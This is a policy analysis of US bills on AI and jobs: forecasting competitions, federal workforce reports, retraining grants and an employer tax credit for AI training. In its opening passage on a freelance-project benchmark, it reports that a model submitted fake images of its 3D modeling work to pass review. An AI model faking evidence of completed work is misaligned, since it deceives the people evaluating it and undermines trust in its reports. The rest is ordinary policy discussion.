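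Better models may not account for the whole increase. An earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5, had scored 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. By then the testers had added a second agent that checked the work and sent it back for correction. They had also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for other models. A government benchmark would need to record such changes, or forecasters might attribute the resulting gains to better models.

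The index is also expensive to run. Its 240 projects cover fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The testers tried replacing the human reviewers with AI, but the AI reviewers overstated one model's score almost threefold. In one 3D modeling task, a model submitted fake images of its work, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D file. Section 201's $7 million would have to cover the prizes, any grants and several years of upkeep, so it might not pay for many tests of this quality.

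The index covers self-contained projects, but many jobs also involve dealing with customers, coordinating with colleagues or working with one's hands. A score of 41.3 percent therefore does not mean that AI could replace 41.3 percent of freelancers, let alone of all workers. Even with a perfect benchmark, forecasters would still have to estimate how quickly employers would adopt AI and whether lower prices would increase demand.

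### Short-range forecasts and the pace of change

Under section 302, the National Science Foundation would run a second competition, for forecasts of near-term events. Questions might concern the best score on an AI benchmark, the share of companies using generative AI, or employment in a particular occupation. The foundation would publish questions and score answers at least every six months. The money could go only to American citizens, permanent residents and US-based organizations, which would exclude many good forecasters abroad. The competition would end five years after enactment, but the section sets no date for it to begin.

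Prizes could reward accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule, and the "informativeness or persuasiveness" of the reasoning. Good explanations would help BLS improve its own forecasts, but a prize for persuasiveness could go to a convincing argument for a wrong forecast. Some questions might also have unreliable answers. For example, the bill suggests asking about reports of AI-related mass layoffs, but New York has had no such reports so far.

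Yearly forecasts of employment could keep up with AI if employers continue to adjust slowly. Customer service jobs fell 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025. At that rate, an occupation of 1 million people would lose 48,000 jobs in a year and still be within a forecast range of 900,000 to 1,100,000 when the next report came out. If employers began cutting 20 percent of jobs a year, employment would fall below that range after about six months, and anyone relying on the forecast might have to wait another six months for a new one.

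Forecasts of what AI can do would go out of date much sooner. An analyst who assumed in October 2025 that agents would fail at nearly all freelance projects would have had to revise that assumption well within a year. The bill sets only a minimum frequency, so DOL could issue new two-year forecasts early if benchmark scores or the competition's forecasts changed sharply.

The delay would be a particular problem for training. Section 403 would require states to consider the forecasts when they update their lists of in-demand occupations, which help determine which courses federal money pays for. A student who started a two-year course because of a year-old forecast would be looking for work three years after BLS made the forecast. This requirement would begin 12 months after enactment, when the first forecasts might still be two months away.

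## The Workforce of the Future Act: federal studies and education grants

The Workforce of the Future Act would depend on forecasts even more than the PREPARE Act, because a federal projection of AI use would determine which workers could enroll in training. The Senate version, S. 3319, dates from 3 December 2025, and the House version, H.R. 6621, from 11 December. Both have the same provisions. Three departments would study AI's effect on the workforce, and two of them would award a total of up to $250 million in grants.

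### What the departments would report

The Secretaries of Labor, Commerce and Education would have to send Congress an interim report six months after enactment, a final report after a year, and an update within three years of the final report. All three must cover the same 12 topics, so the departments could not use the interim report just to describe their plans.

The grants depend mostly on the second topic, a list of the industries and occupations where the departments expect AI use to grow most. For these, the departments must also judge whether AI is likely to make workers more capable or displace them, and give the usual level of education. Other topics include:

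- which workforce data researchers need, and how much of it private companies own
- how AI will affect the quality of jobs in the listed industries and occupations
- which groups of workers stand to gain or lose, by race, gender, age, disability, income and region
- which skills people will need "over the next decades" to build, run or work alongside AI
- how colleges and unions could teach those skills, and what they would need to do it
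- ways to limit the loss of earnings among the most vulnerable groups

The departments would have to consult colleges, unions, state agencies, and companies of all sizes. Six months is very little time for that. The bill also authorizes no money for the reports, since the two sums it authorizes are both for the grant programs.

A similar study came out almost 23 months late. In a defense law finalized on 1 January 2021, Congress ordered the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI's effect on the workforce, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). The study was due within two years, according to *CIV: National Academies Artificial Intelligence Impact Study on Workforce*. The Academies released it on 21 November 2024, the date of Blatt's (2024) announcement, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to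 Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*.

The resulting book, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), advised policymakers to allow for "wide error bands" and a range of possible outcomes. The Workforce of the Future Act asks for a list but not for ranges or probabilities. It also lacks scoring rules like the PREPARE Act's, so nobody would have to check whether AI use grew where the departments predicted.

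### Grants for courses and teachers

The Department of Education could set aside up to $4 million (2.5 percent) of its $160 million for technical assistance, evaluation and sharing results. It would put half of the rest toward expanding courses and half toward developing and recruiting teachers, or at least $78 million each.

State and local education agencies, tribal schools, colleges, unions and state workforce agencies could apply for the education grants, alone or together. The same organizations could apply for the worker training grants. Employers could not apply for either. All grants would last three to five years.

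Applicants for course grants would need a plan to give every high school student they serve access to technology education within five years. They would also need to plan a sequence of lessons for younger children, starting in prekindergarten. Grantees would train teachers, provide learning materials and internet access, support students from underrepresented groups, and ask companies for feedback on the curriculum. They could spend no more than 15 percent of a grant on equipment.

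The teacher grants could pay for professional development, or for tuition and loan repayments for people who go on to teach technology. A laid-off programmer could use this money to become a teacher, one of the few ways the education grants might help someone who has lost a job to AI.

The bill defines "emerging and advanced technology" mostly as ordinary computer science. AI is one of 20 topics, alongside logic, databases and programming languages, so a school could probably use the grant for a conventional coding course.

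The bill cites demand for technology workers as one reason for such courses, but its figures are inconsistent. According to one finding, technology occupations will grow by 377,500 jobs a year between 2022 and 2032, or almost 3.8 million in total. The next finding projects 660,000 new jobs by 2032. The larger figure appears to count all job openings, including those left by people who retire or change occupation.

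### Who could get worker training

DOL's $90 million would fund training for people with a high school diploma or its equivalent who either work in a listed industry or occupation, or lost a job in one involuntarily and are eligible for unemployment insurance. The job loss may have happened as early as a year before enactment.

The table shows how these rules would apply to people connected with Larkfield, the invented insurer, if the departments list both claims clerks and the insurance industry.

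| Person | Eligible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk still at Larkfield | Yes | Works in a listed occupation |
| Claims clerk laid off three months ago, drawing benefits | Yes | Lost a job in a listed occupation |
| Claims clerk laid off ten months ago, whose benefits have run out | Probably not | No longer eligible for unemployment insurance |
| Claims clerk without a high school diploma | No | Diploma required |
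| Security guard on Larkfield's staff | Probably | Works in a listed industry |
| Graduate whom Larkfield would once have hired as a trainee, now working in a café | No | Never worked in a listed industry or occupation |

The clerk laid off ten months ago is a common case. Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that unemployment benefits currently last up to 26 weeks. Anyone who lost a job on the day the bill became law could run out of benefits at about the time the first list appeared, and anyone who lost one a year earlier would have run out long before. The sponsors may have meant people who were eligible when they lost their jobs, but the bill doesn't include that wording.

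Excluding the graduate is odd, because the sponsors cite graduates who cannot find work as a reason for the bill. If AI mainly slows hiring, as some research on young workers suggests, the people it harms most may have no job to lose and so would not qualify.

DOL would have to give priority to unions that represent workers in a listed industry or occupation, and to groups of applicants that include such a union. A community college could therefore improve its chances by partnering with one. This could give workers a say in their training, and applicants would have to explain how they would use workers' views in designing it. But in much of the private sector, few office workers, such as insurance clerks, belong to unions. The priority could draw money toward entertainment, schools and government, where unions are stronger, even if AI is displacing more people elsewhere.

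### Evaluating the grants

Both departments would have to authorize outside evaluations of whether the funded programs could grow. DOL's evaluators would also assess whether involving workers in course design makes training more relevant and improves completion and employment. The bill doesn't require them to compare trainees with similar people who got no training. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell how many trainees would have found jobs anyway.

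Grantees would report at least twice a year on how they spent the money and how many people they served, broken down by race, ethnicity and gender. Those in the worker program would also have to supply WIOA performance data, such as trainees' later employment and earnings.

Within five years of the first grant, the two departments would advise Congress on how to expand the programs, but the bill doesn't mention advice on whether to expand them. It requires the departments to base their advice on the grantees' twice-yearly reports and doesn't mention the outside evaluations. The only results those reports must include are numbers of people served, so a popular course that led nobody to a job could look like a success.

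### How a mistake in the list would affect the grants

GovAI's doubt about identifying the workers AI will displace matters more here than in the PREPARE Act, where a bad forecast might only mislead the people who used it. Under this act, a bad list would directly exclude workers from training, and their union could lose its priority for a grant.

Even an accurate list could include the wrong workers, because it would rank them by growth in AI use rather than expected job losses. Suppose the departments expect the share of nurses using AI at work to rise from 10 to 60 percent, and the share of programmers from 80 to 90 percent. Nurses could make the list because AI helps with their paperwork, while programmers might not, even if companies were already laying them off.

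For people still in work, the bill adds that the growth must be likely to affect job opportunities or wages significantly. That might exclude the nurses, though a rise in their pay would seem to meet the test just as a fall would. The added condition could not make the programmers eligible again. The sponsors probably intended something simpler. *Representatives Cleaver, Lee Introduce Bill to Prepare Workers and Next Generation* (2024), from the Office of Rep. Emanuel Cleaver, described the training as being for occupations "projected to see worker displacement", but neither the 2024 bill nor this one uses that test.

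The departments would also have to decide what to train people for. The National Academies considered demand for new kinds of expertise even harder to predict than which kinds AI would replace. They suggested that AI might make hands-on work more valuable, including care work, construction and repair. Training under the bill must help people get or keep "high-skill, high-wage jobs in in-demand sectors". An electrician's course might qualify, but a home care course probably would not, because the pay is low.

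The funding date makes this worse. If the bill had become law on the day senators introduced it, the interim report would have been due on 3 June 2026 and the final one on 3 December. The only fiscal year with authorized funding ended between those dates, on 30 September. DOL would have had 17 weeks after the interim report to invite applications, judge them and award the grants. DOL would have missed the fiscal year if it had waited for the final list or if the interim report had come four months late, unless the spending law made the money available for longer.

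Relying on the interim list has its own risk. A union could win a five-year grant to retrain claims clerks, only for the final report to leave them off the list, and the bill doesn't specify whether the union could keep enrolling them. Nobody could qualify until the first list came out, so it is also hard to see how DOL could offer workers the "immediate support and training" promised in the Office of Rep. LaMonica McIver's *Reps. McIver, Cleaver Reintroduce Bill to Protect and Prepare Workers* (2025).

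### Why schools would get most of the money

Schools and teachers would get 64 percent of the $250 million. A child who starts prekindergarten in 2027 will finish high school in about 2041. Much of this spending would therefore not help people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

The sponsors want to address a shortage of skilled workers as well as protect workers from AI. The Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Workforce of the Future Act* (2025) begins with the shortage, which is in biotechnology, AI and quantum computing, and warns that the United States could lose its lead over countries such as China. The office expects demand for science and technology jobs to rise 23 percent by 2030. The document then turns to job losses, citing an MIT estimate that AI could replace nearly 12 percent of the workforce, though that estimate measures exposure to AI and does not forecast layoffs.

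Fairness is another reason for spending on schools. According to the bill's findings, only 44 percent of middle schools and 57.5 percent of secondary schools offer good technology courses that include programming, and poor, minority and rural communities are the most likely to lack them. Cleaver and McIver both emphasize this unequal access. It's a good argument for teaching computing more widely, but it would apply even if AI never displaced any workers.

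The two aims could also conflict. Computing is among the fields most exposed to AI, and the departments might conclude that employers will need fewer programmers just as the grants pay schools to teach more programming. The Education Secretary would have to consider the reports when awarding grants, but the law would still list the same subjects. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instead focuses largely on apprenticeships for electricians, heating and cooling technicians and others who build AI infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *Amid AI boom, Senate Democrats eye agency-led push to protect workers*.

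OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft endorsed the bill, along with unions for teachers, engineers and actors. Some of the endorsers would benefit directly. The American Federation of Teachers represents people whose training the bill would fund, and all the unions could apply for grants.

### The 2024 version

Senators Laphonza Butler and Mazie Hirono introduced an earlier version in September 2024, and Cleaver and Barbara Lee led it in the House. U.S. Congress' *Workforce of the Future Act of 2024* (2024) divided the same $250 million in the same way, but much else has changed since.

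| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the reports | Labor, Education, National Science Foundation | Labor, Education, Commerce |
| Interim and final reports due | After 1 and 2 years | After 6 months and 1 year |
| Update due | Within 5 years of the final report | Within 3 years |
| Years of funding | Fiscal years 2025–2029 | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Length of grants | Up to 5 years | 3 to 5 years |
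| Workers eligible | Only those still employed | Also some who have lost jobs |
| Priority for unions | No | Yes |

Admitting people who have lost their jobs is a clear improvement, and so are the faster reports. But the old bill's slower reports fitted its funding better, because DOL could have spread its awards over five fiscal years and made most of them after the final list came out. The sponsors halved the wait for that list but cut the funding period from five years to one.

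The new bill also drops a goal of building trainees' "broader transferable skills, not just specialized technical skills". That goal was worth keeping, since transferable skills are a sensible hedge when nobody knows which occupations will grow.

### Where the bill stands

The 2024 bill expired when the previous Congress ended, and AGORA's *Workforce of the Future Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. The current bill was still at the earliest stage in August 2026 and looks likely to expire too. The House version had gained four sponsors by May, for a total of nine, according to a tracker of U.S. Congress bills.

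Blunt Rochester is the senior Democrat on an education subcommittee of the Senate committee that has the bill, but Republicans control the committee. The subcommittee held a hearing on workforce development six days after the bill's introduction, according to the Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senator Blunt Rochester Leads HELP Subcommittee Democrats, Examines 21st Century Workforce Development* (2025).

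If the sponsors introduce the bill a third time in the next Congress, they could restore the five-year funding period and base eligibility on expected job losses instead of growth in AI use.

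## The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act: retraining pilots for workers displaced by automation

The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act would fund pilot projects to retrain workers who have lost their jobs to automation or are likely to. It would not use a federal list of occupations to decide who gets the training. The Senate version, S. 3877, and the House version, H.R. 7585, were introduced a day apart in February 2026. Both would also add automation to the law on National Dislocated Worker Grants, which the Department of Labor awards after large job losses.

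### How WIOA serves dislocated workers today

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, most laid-off workers qualify as dislocated in one of two ways. Some have lost a job or received notice, are eligible for unemployment insurance or have used it up, and are unlikely to return to their old industry or occupation. Others are losing their jobs because a site is closing or making a substantial layoff, and they don't have to show that they are unlikely to return.

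Local offices need a way to decide what "unlikely" means. One way to qualify on the Atlanta Regional Commission's *Dislocated Worker Worksheet* (2017) is to have worked in an industry or occupation that is declining, according to state and local data.

Dislocated workers can get career advice, training and help with job searches through a local job center. Funding from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) can also pay for transport, child care and housing if they need these to take part. Local workforce boards choose the mix of career services and training, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

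States share about $1.095 billion for this work in the program year that began in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026). The department divides the money based on unemployment from October 2024 to September 2025, and no state's share can rise by more than 30 percent in a year. A state where AI layoffs began in early 2026 would therefore get nothing extra for them until July 2027 at the earliest.

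### National Dislocated Worker Grants

DOL has a national reserve of about $297 million for needs that the formula does not cover. States, local boards and other capable organizations can apply for grants from it, and the U.S. Code requires DOL to decide within 45 days. The usual ground for a grant is a layoff or closure that affects at least 50 workers. Several smaller layoffs within 12 months can also qualify if together they have significantly raised local unemployment.

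The grants are modest. A U.S. Department of Labor page lists 17 active ones, which have received about $27.7 million so far, an average of $1.6 million each. Most are named for manufacturers, mills or mines, including Boeing, Tyson Foods and a Montana lumber mill.

Texas received a little over $1 million in grants after Tesla laid off 2,700 people at its Austin factory. Gordon Lafer, a labor researcher at the University of Oregon, told Manufacturing Dive that this came to about $370 per person if everyone enrolled. He said that training someone for a real trade, such as electrician or long-haul truck driver, typically costs more than ten times as much. The Texas Workforce Commission defended the grants, saying they had helped people advance their careers and find more stable work.

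### What adding automation would change

Current law allows these grants for "major economic dislocations, such as plant closures, mass layoffs" and military base closures. The bill would add "advances in automation technology" to the start of that list. But the list is already open-ended because of the words "such as", and DOL's regulations let the Secretary recognize other events.

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (DOL) used that power to respond to AI. Its *Rapid Reskill Employment Recovery National Dislocated Worker Grants (Reskill DWGs)* (2026) invited applications from anywhere in the country without requiring proof of a local layoff. The qualifying event was "the broad and accelerating economic transformation driven by AI". DOL offered about $50 million, but on 20 October it announced awards of $95.5 million to 20 projects in 17 states (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The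 awards total more than twice what the bill would authorize for a year.

The new wording would therefore add little to DOL's powers, though it would make them harder to dispute. DOL closed applications on 3 August, and a later Secretary might not repeat the offer. Even under the bill, a Secretary could refuse every application that cited automation, because the law permits these grants but doesn't require them.

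The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) describes a choice for Congress between writing AI into the law, which could give training programs a lasting direction, and using general wording, which leaves DOL and the states free to adapt and experiment. DOL's quick move in June is one argument for general wording.

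The extra money might matter more. The bill would authorize $40 million a year for five years on top of the reserve, an increase of about 13 percent. If a trade course costs at least $3,700, as Lafer's comparison implies, $40 million would pay for at most about 10,800 people a year to take one, a small fraction of the number of job cuts employers are blaming on AI.

The bill authorizes the $40 million for the whole section of WIOA on these grants, which also covers temporary jobs after hurricanes and other disasters, so the money would not be set aside for automation. Congress can also cut the reserve by more than the bill would add. Manufacturing Dive reported that the government took back $75 million in 2025 under a stopgap spending law.

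The bill would not change who can get help from these grants. Participants must be dislocated workers, and DOL's guidance excludes nearly everyone who still has a job and has not received notice of losing it. But nobody has to prove why a worker was laid off, so a machinist who lost a job to foreign competition can join a project that DOL funded because of AI. This avoids having to determine whether AI caused a layoff, but it also means the money is not directed to the people AI has displaced.

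### The new pilot grants

The pilot projects would be a separate program, with grants of up to four years. According to the text in the Congressional Record (2026), applicants would have to be partnerships that include several employers in an industry, a labor representative, a college or other training provider, a workforce board and an economic development organization. Places that already have such a partnership would have an advantage.

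The partnership could spend the grant on:

- training, including courses that combine basic education with job skills
- stipends for people in training
- job search and other "transitional assistance" for workers in industries with high rates of job loss
- equipment and technology for the courses
- help for employers in creating a staff position to support the training

This list doesn't include child care or transport. The bill mentions them only in its rules for ranking applications, which favor partnerships that offer them. A partnership might be able to count them as transitional assistance, or get a local board to pay for them with regular WIOA money. Otherwise, workers would have to pay for them out of their stipends, and the bill doesn't set a stipend amount.

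DOL would first favor areas where a high percentage of people face barriers to employment. This group includes people with low incomes or disabilities, people aged 55 or older, single parents and the long-term unemployed. The risk of automation would count only if money remained, and then only as one of several alternative criteria. This order makes more sense as a way to fight poverty than as a response to AI, because a poor area with little automation could rank ahead of a city about to lose thousands of office jobs.

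Another of those alternatives oddly favors partnerships that train current workers and whose employers intend to refill those workers' old posts. An employer that plans to refill a post presumably doesn't expect automation to eliminate it. The rule would help people move up in a growing company but would do little for someone whose job is about to disappear.

Every application must also include a plan for "technology-based skills training". The bill suggests coding, systems engineering and computer security, but some of these skills are highly exposed to AI. A partnership training care workers could probably meet the requirement with a short course on electronic records, and in many places that would be a better use of the money.

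The table compares the pilots with the help that already exists.

| | Regular WIOA program | National Dislocated Worker Grants | Pilots under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | States, by formula | States, local boards and others | Partnerships |
| People still in their jobs | The bill would let local boards train those at risk from automation | Mostly excluded | Included if "likely to become" dislocated |
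| Must automation be the cause? | No | No | Yes |
| Child care and transport | Allowed | Allowed | Favored in the ranking, but not a listed use |
| Money | $1.095 billion this program year | From a reserve of about $297 million | No amount set |

As the last row shows, the bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" for the pilots, so Congress could provide $1 million or $1 billion. This uncertainty is a weakness for a program that needs five kinds of partner to commit for years.

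### What Congress would learn from the pilots

A partnership would have up to a year after its project ended to report its results, so the report on a four-year project could come five years after the award. The report would include the number of people trained, the number who found new positions, the earnings of those who finished, and the percentage of those who finished who were in work or education two and four quarters later.

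Counting only people who finish could make a weak course look good. If 100 people enroll, 50 finish and 40 of those later have jobs, the partnership would report a success rate of 80 percent, even though only 40 percent of enrollees finished and found work. Someone who had moved on to another course would also count as a success. The bill also doesn't require data on what people earned before they lost their jobs, so Congress couldn't tell whether they had recovered their old pay.

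DOL's June grants have stronger rules than the bill. Grantees must set a goal for how much workers' earnings change from their level before the layoff. If DOL decides to measure the program's impact, grantees must also help assign places by lottery, which allows a fair comparison with applicants who didn't get in. The sponsors could improve their bill considerably by copying these two rules.

### Does "automation" include AI in an office?

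The bill defines automation as "a device, process, or system that functions without continuous input from an operator", and its examples include data analytics, 3-D printing, robots and autonomous vehicles. It never mentions artificial intelligence. Most of the examples are easier to picture in a factory than in an office, but the definition isn't limited to machinery.

A chatbot that answers customers by itself clearly fits the bill's definition, as does an AI system that reads insurance claims. AI that needs a person's instructions at every step is harder to classify. If a language model drafts replies when service agents ask for them, and 60 agents can now do the work of 100, the other 40 may have lost their jobs to a system that needs continuous input. A lawyer could argue that the bill covers them because its examples include "worker augmentation technology", although it lists that phrase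 alongside robotics. A grant officer would probably decide in the 40 workers' favor, but the sponsors could settle the question by naming AI in the definition.

The definition covers ordinary software and factory machines as well as AI. This breadth is an advantage because nobody would have to decide which of them eliminated a job, though someone would still have to decide whether the cause was automation or falling sales.

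### Who is "likely to become" dislocated?

The bill gives no test for this phrase. It doesn't specify how likely the job loss must be, or whether it must be likely within six months or ten years. A grant officer at DOL would judge a partnership's plan, and the partnership would presumably then choose individual workers.

Official data would help only a little, because BLS's ten-year projections cover the whole country and its AI exposure categories are not job forecasts.

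An employer's own plans would be better evidence. If an insurer has bought a system to answer calls and expects to need 70 fewer agents by March, its agents are at risk. The bill encourages plans to retrain workers instead of laying them off, which gives employers some reason to reveal expected job cuts early. Many would still hesitate to tell a union and a workforce board about layoffs they had not yet announced to staff.

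DOL could ask applicants for two pieces of evidence, such as a local decline in the occupation and a named employer's plan to automate. Without such a rule, two partnerships could treat the same job differently.

### One customer service worker

Suppose the bill has become law and a partnership near Larkfield, the invented insurer, has won a pilot grant. Larkfield's chatbot now handles most calls, so the company is laying off 70 of its 200 full-time service agents on 1 March 2028. One of them is Denise, who has a young son.

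| When | What happens to Denise |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Larkfield gives notice. She already counts as a dislocated worker, because she has notice of a substantial layoff. |
| March | She loses her job and claims unemployment insurance. The partnership accepts that the chatbot was the cause. |
| April | She starts an eight-month course to become a medical assistant. The grant pays for the course and a stipend of $150 a week. |
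| End of August | Her 26 weeks of unemployment benefits run out. The stipend continues. |
| End of November | She finishes the course, and the partnership helps her look for work. |
| Spring and fall 2029 | The partnership records whether she is working or studying. |

The stipend would not cover both child care and rent, so Denise would need help from the job center's regular WIOA money or from a relative. September to November would be the hardest months, because she would have no unemployment benefits and no wages.

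If there were no pilot nearby, the local board could apply for a National Dislocated Worker Grant. The layoff of 70 people would qualify under today's rules, so the bill's new wording would not affect her. The grant could also pay her living costs after her benefits ran out, but only if she had enrolled in training within 13 weeks of the layoff, which would be the end of May. If she spent the spring applying to other call centers and enrolled in July, she could still take the course but would miss those payments. The bill sets no such deadline for the pilots' stipends.

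The pilot would matter more to the 130 agents who kept their jobs. If Larkfield expected the chatbot to replace them too, they could start training before they were laid off.

### The sponsors' case and the bill's prospects

The sponsors mainly argue that the United States spends too little on training. According to the Office of Senator Raphael Warnock's *Warnock, Durbin Introduce Bill Supporting American Workforce in Automation Era*, the country spends about 0.1 percent of GDP on programs that help people find work or train for it, less than half the level of 30 years ago. The National Skills Coalition, which supports the bill, calculates that inflation and cuts have reduced the value of funding for the Department of Labor's workforce programs by nearly half over 25 years.

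The bill would do little to close the gap in training spending that it describes. According to its findings, the United States would have to spend nearly $8.5 billion on training to match the average in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The bill's $40 million a year for dislocated worker grants is about half of one percent of that.

The Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Warnock, Schneider Introduce Investing In Tomorrow’s Workforce Act* cites an estimate that automation could put nearly 50 percent of American jobs at risk, and another of 14 to 25 percent for Illinois. The state's economy is not unusual enough to explain the difference, so the two estimates probably measure different things. Neither is a forecast of layoffs. The case for better training doesn't depend on these estimates, since people who lose their jobs need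 help regardless of how many there are.

Lafer objects to more than the size of the grants, arguing that existing programs for laid-off workers mainly serve the political needs of employers and elected officials, and that only creating jobs would really help. That claim is too sweeping for places with many vacancies that local people lack the skills to fill, but it is a fair warning for a town whose main employer has closed.

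A 2023 version of the bill, S. 2722, expired with the previous Congress. As of June 2026, a tracker of congressional bills showed no action on the current Senate version beyond its referral to committee. The House version was also in committee in April.

The House bill differs from the Senate bill mainly in that its pilots and funding would start a year later. The Senate bill starts in fiscal year 2026, which is already over, so its $200 million for dislocated worker grants is in effect $160 million. The House bill would still provide the full $200 million.

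The sponsors could also try to add their provisions to a broader rewrite of WIOA. One such House bill, *H.R. 8210*, would already amend the definition of a dislocated worker.

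## The AI Workforce Training Act: a tax credit for employers

The AI Workforce Training Act, H.R. 7576, would give employers a tax credit for teaching their staff about AI. A business could subtract 30 percent of its training costs from its income tax, up to $2,500 per employee each year. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 13 February 2026. Officials would not need to forecast which jobs AI will eliminate or choose who gets the money, but the credit would cover training only for people who already have jobs.

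### What an employer could claim

The bill's text, from U.S. Congress, lists three kinds of expense:

- whatever an employee needs to enroll in or attend an accredited AI training program
- the employee's wages during the program
- the cost of developing or providing AI training in-house

Suitable subjects include prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for AI systems), data literacy, the basics of machine learning, and AI ethics. The sponsors want workers to learn to "use, manage, and build AI systems", according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026). That could include anything from an afternoon of learning to use a chatbot to months of learning to program.

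The bill doesn't define AI or specify who must accredit an outside program. In-house training needs no accreditation, so a company could presumably get around the requirement by hiring an unaccredited program's instructor to teach in its own office. The bill lets the Treasury write rules against abuse, which it could use to tighten this. The Treasury would also have to decide whether wages, the largest cost of many courses, count during in-house training, because the bill's wording is unclear.

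An employer reaches the $2,500 cap by spending about $8,333 on one person. Most short courses cost much less. Suppose Larkfield, the invented insurer, sends its 50 remaining claims clerks on a 40-hour accredited course that costs $1,200 per clerk. The clerks earn $30 an hour, so fees and wages come to $2,400 each. The credit is $720 per clerk, or $36,000 in all.

If a manager who earns $200 an hour takes the same course, the cost is $9,200 and Larkfield gets the full $2,500. The bill has no earnings limit, so the credit is generally largest for the best-paid staff.

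Even the cap may be less strict than it appears. The bill limits an employer's credit to $2,500 "for each employee" it trains, which could mean one combined limit for the whole company. Under that reading, Larkfield's limit for the 51 people on the course would be $127,500, and it could claim the full 30 percent for its manager too. The cap would also rise with inflation from 2027. If prices rose by 3 percent in 2026, the cap would be $2,575 per employee in 2027.

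### What the credit is worth after tax

Employers can normally deduct training costs from their taxable profits. For a corporation that pays the 21 percent federal rate, a $1,000 course therefore costs $790 after tax. To prevent a double benefit, the bill would bar any other credit or deduction for the same expense "to the extent of the amount of such credit". An employer that received a $300 credit for that course could deduct only the remaining $700.

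| For a $1,000 course | No credit | Credit as the bill words it | Credit if the whole deduction were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Remaining deduction | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |
| Tax saved by the deduction | $210 | $147 | $0 |
| Cost to the employer after tax | $790 | $553 | $700 |
| Gain from the credit | | $237 | $90 |

The employer's net gain is 23.7 percent of the training cost. A reader who missed the phrase about "the extent" would assume that the employer loses the whole deduction, and would put the gain at only 9 percent. Under that rule, an employer that spent $12,000 on training one person would give up a deduction worth $2,520 to get a credit of $2,500.

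Larkfield's $36,000 credit for its clerks would leave it $28,440 better off. A business owner who pays personal income tax on the profits at 37 percent would gain a little less, 18.9 percent of the cost, because each dollar of lost deduction would add more to the owner's tax bill.

The credit can reduce a tax bill but can't produce a refund. A startup that is losing money would have to save the credit for a later year, and a nonprofit hospital that owes no income tax would get nothing.

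### Training that employers would have bought anyway

A reasonable argument for subsidizing this kind of training is that an employer that teaches general skills may lose the trained worker to a rival, and so may train too few people. That risk is real for AI training, because knowing how to use a common AI system is useful in almost any job.

The main objection is that much of the money would go to employers that were going to pay for the training anyway, which economists call deadweight. Larkfield, for example, decided to train its 50 clerks before anyone offered it a credit. The bill's start date guarantees some deadweight, because the credit would apply to tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. If the bill became law this month, employers could claim for courses that their staff had already finished in the spring.

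British evidence suggests that deadweight can be very high. From 2002, the government's Employer Training Pilots offered employers free or subsidized courses for staff with few qualifications and compensated employers for giving staff paid time off to train. *The Impact of the Employer Training Pilots on the Take-up of Training* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2005) compared changes in training in pilot areas with changes in similar areas outside the program. In the first year, about 4 percent of eligible employers in the first pilot areas took part, but the program raised the share providing such training by only an estimated 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. On that estimate, 85 to 90 percent of participating employers would have provided the training anyway.

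The estimate is imprecise. Deadweight could have been as low as 65 percent, or the pilots might have added nothing. A later version, *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011), found no statistically significant effect on training in the first three years. This result is discouraging because the pilots were more generous than the American credit would be.

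If 12.5 percent of the training claimed under H.R. 7576 were new, each $100 of claims would include $12.50 of extra training and cost the government $23.70, or about $1.90 per extra dollar of training. If 35 percent were new (a deadweight of 65 percent), the cost would fall to about 68 cents per extra dollar, which might be reasonable.

Tax breaks can also change when employers train people without changing how much they train. In 1998 the Netherlands gave employers an extra deduction for training workers aged 40 or older, which cut the cost of that training by 14 percent. Workers just over 40 were soon 15 to 20 percent more likely to get training than those just under 40. But Leuven and Oosterbeek (2004), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, concluded that employers had mostly postponed courses until workers were old enough to qualify. The American credit has no age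 limit, but it favors training in AI, so an employer could replace a course on safety or bookkeeping with one on AI, or add an hour about chatbots to a spreadsheet course and rename it.

Other subsidies have had similar problems. The *Evaluation of the Employer Ownership of Skills Pilot, Round 1* found that a later British program, which gave employers direct access to public training money, did not significantly increase the number of staff trained. *Does the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit Create Jobs at Subsidized Firms?* estimated from a survey of more than 3,500 employers that at least 70 percent of the credits under an old U.S. hiring program went to employers for workers they would have hired anyway.

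The best evidence on the other side comes from state grants. In *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?*, Dillon, Kahn and colleagues (2025) followed employers that received public money in 18 states to train their own workers. Employment at these firms grew relative to similar firms for years afterward, and their job advertisements shifted toward less skilled positions. The researchers conclude that the grants did not simply replace private spending. They also found more grants in places where employers compete hardest for workers, as the poaching argument predicts.

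But a firm may apply for a training grant because it is about to expand, and comparing it with firms of similar size and past growth can't fully rule that out. Most of the grant programs also required a recognized credential, a raise for the trainees and a promise to keep them for a set period, none of which H.R. 7576 requires. Under the bill, Larkfield could claim the credit in March for clerks it laid off in June.

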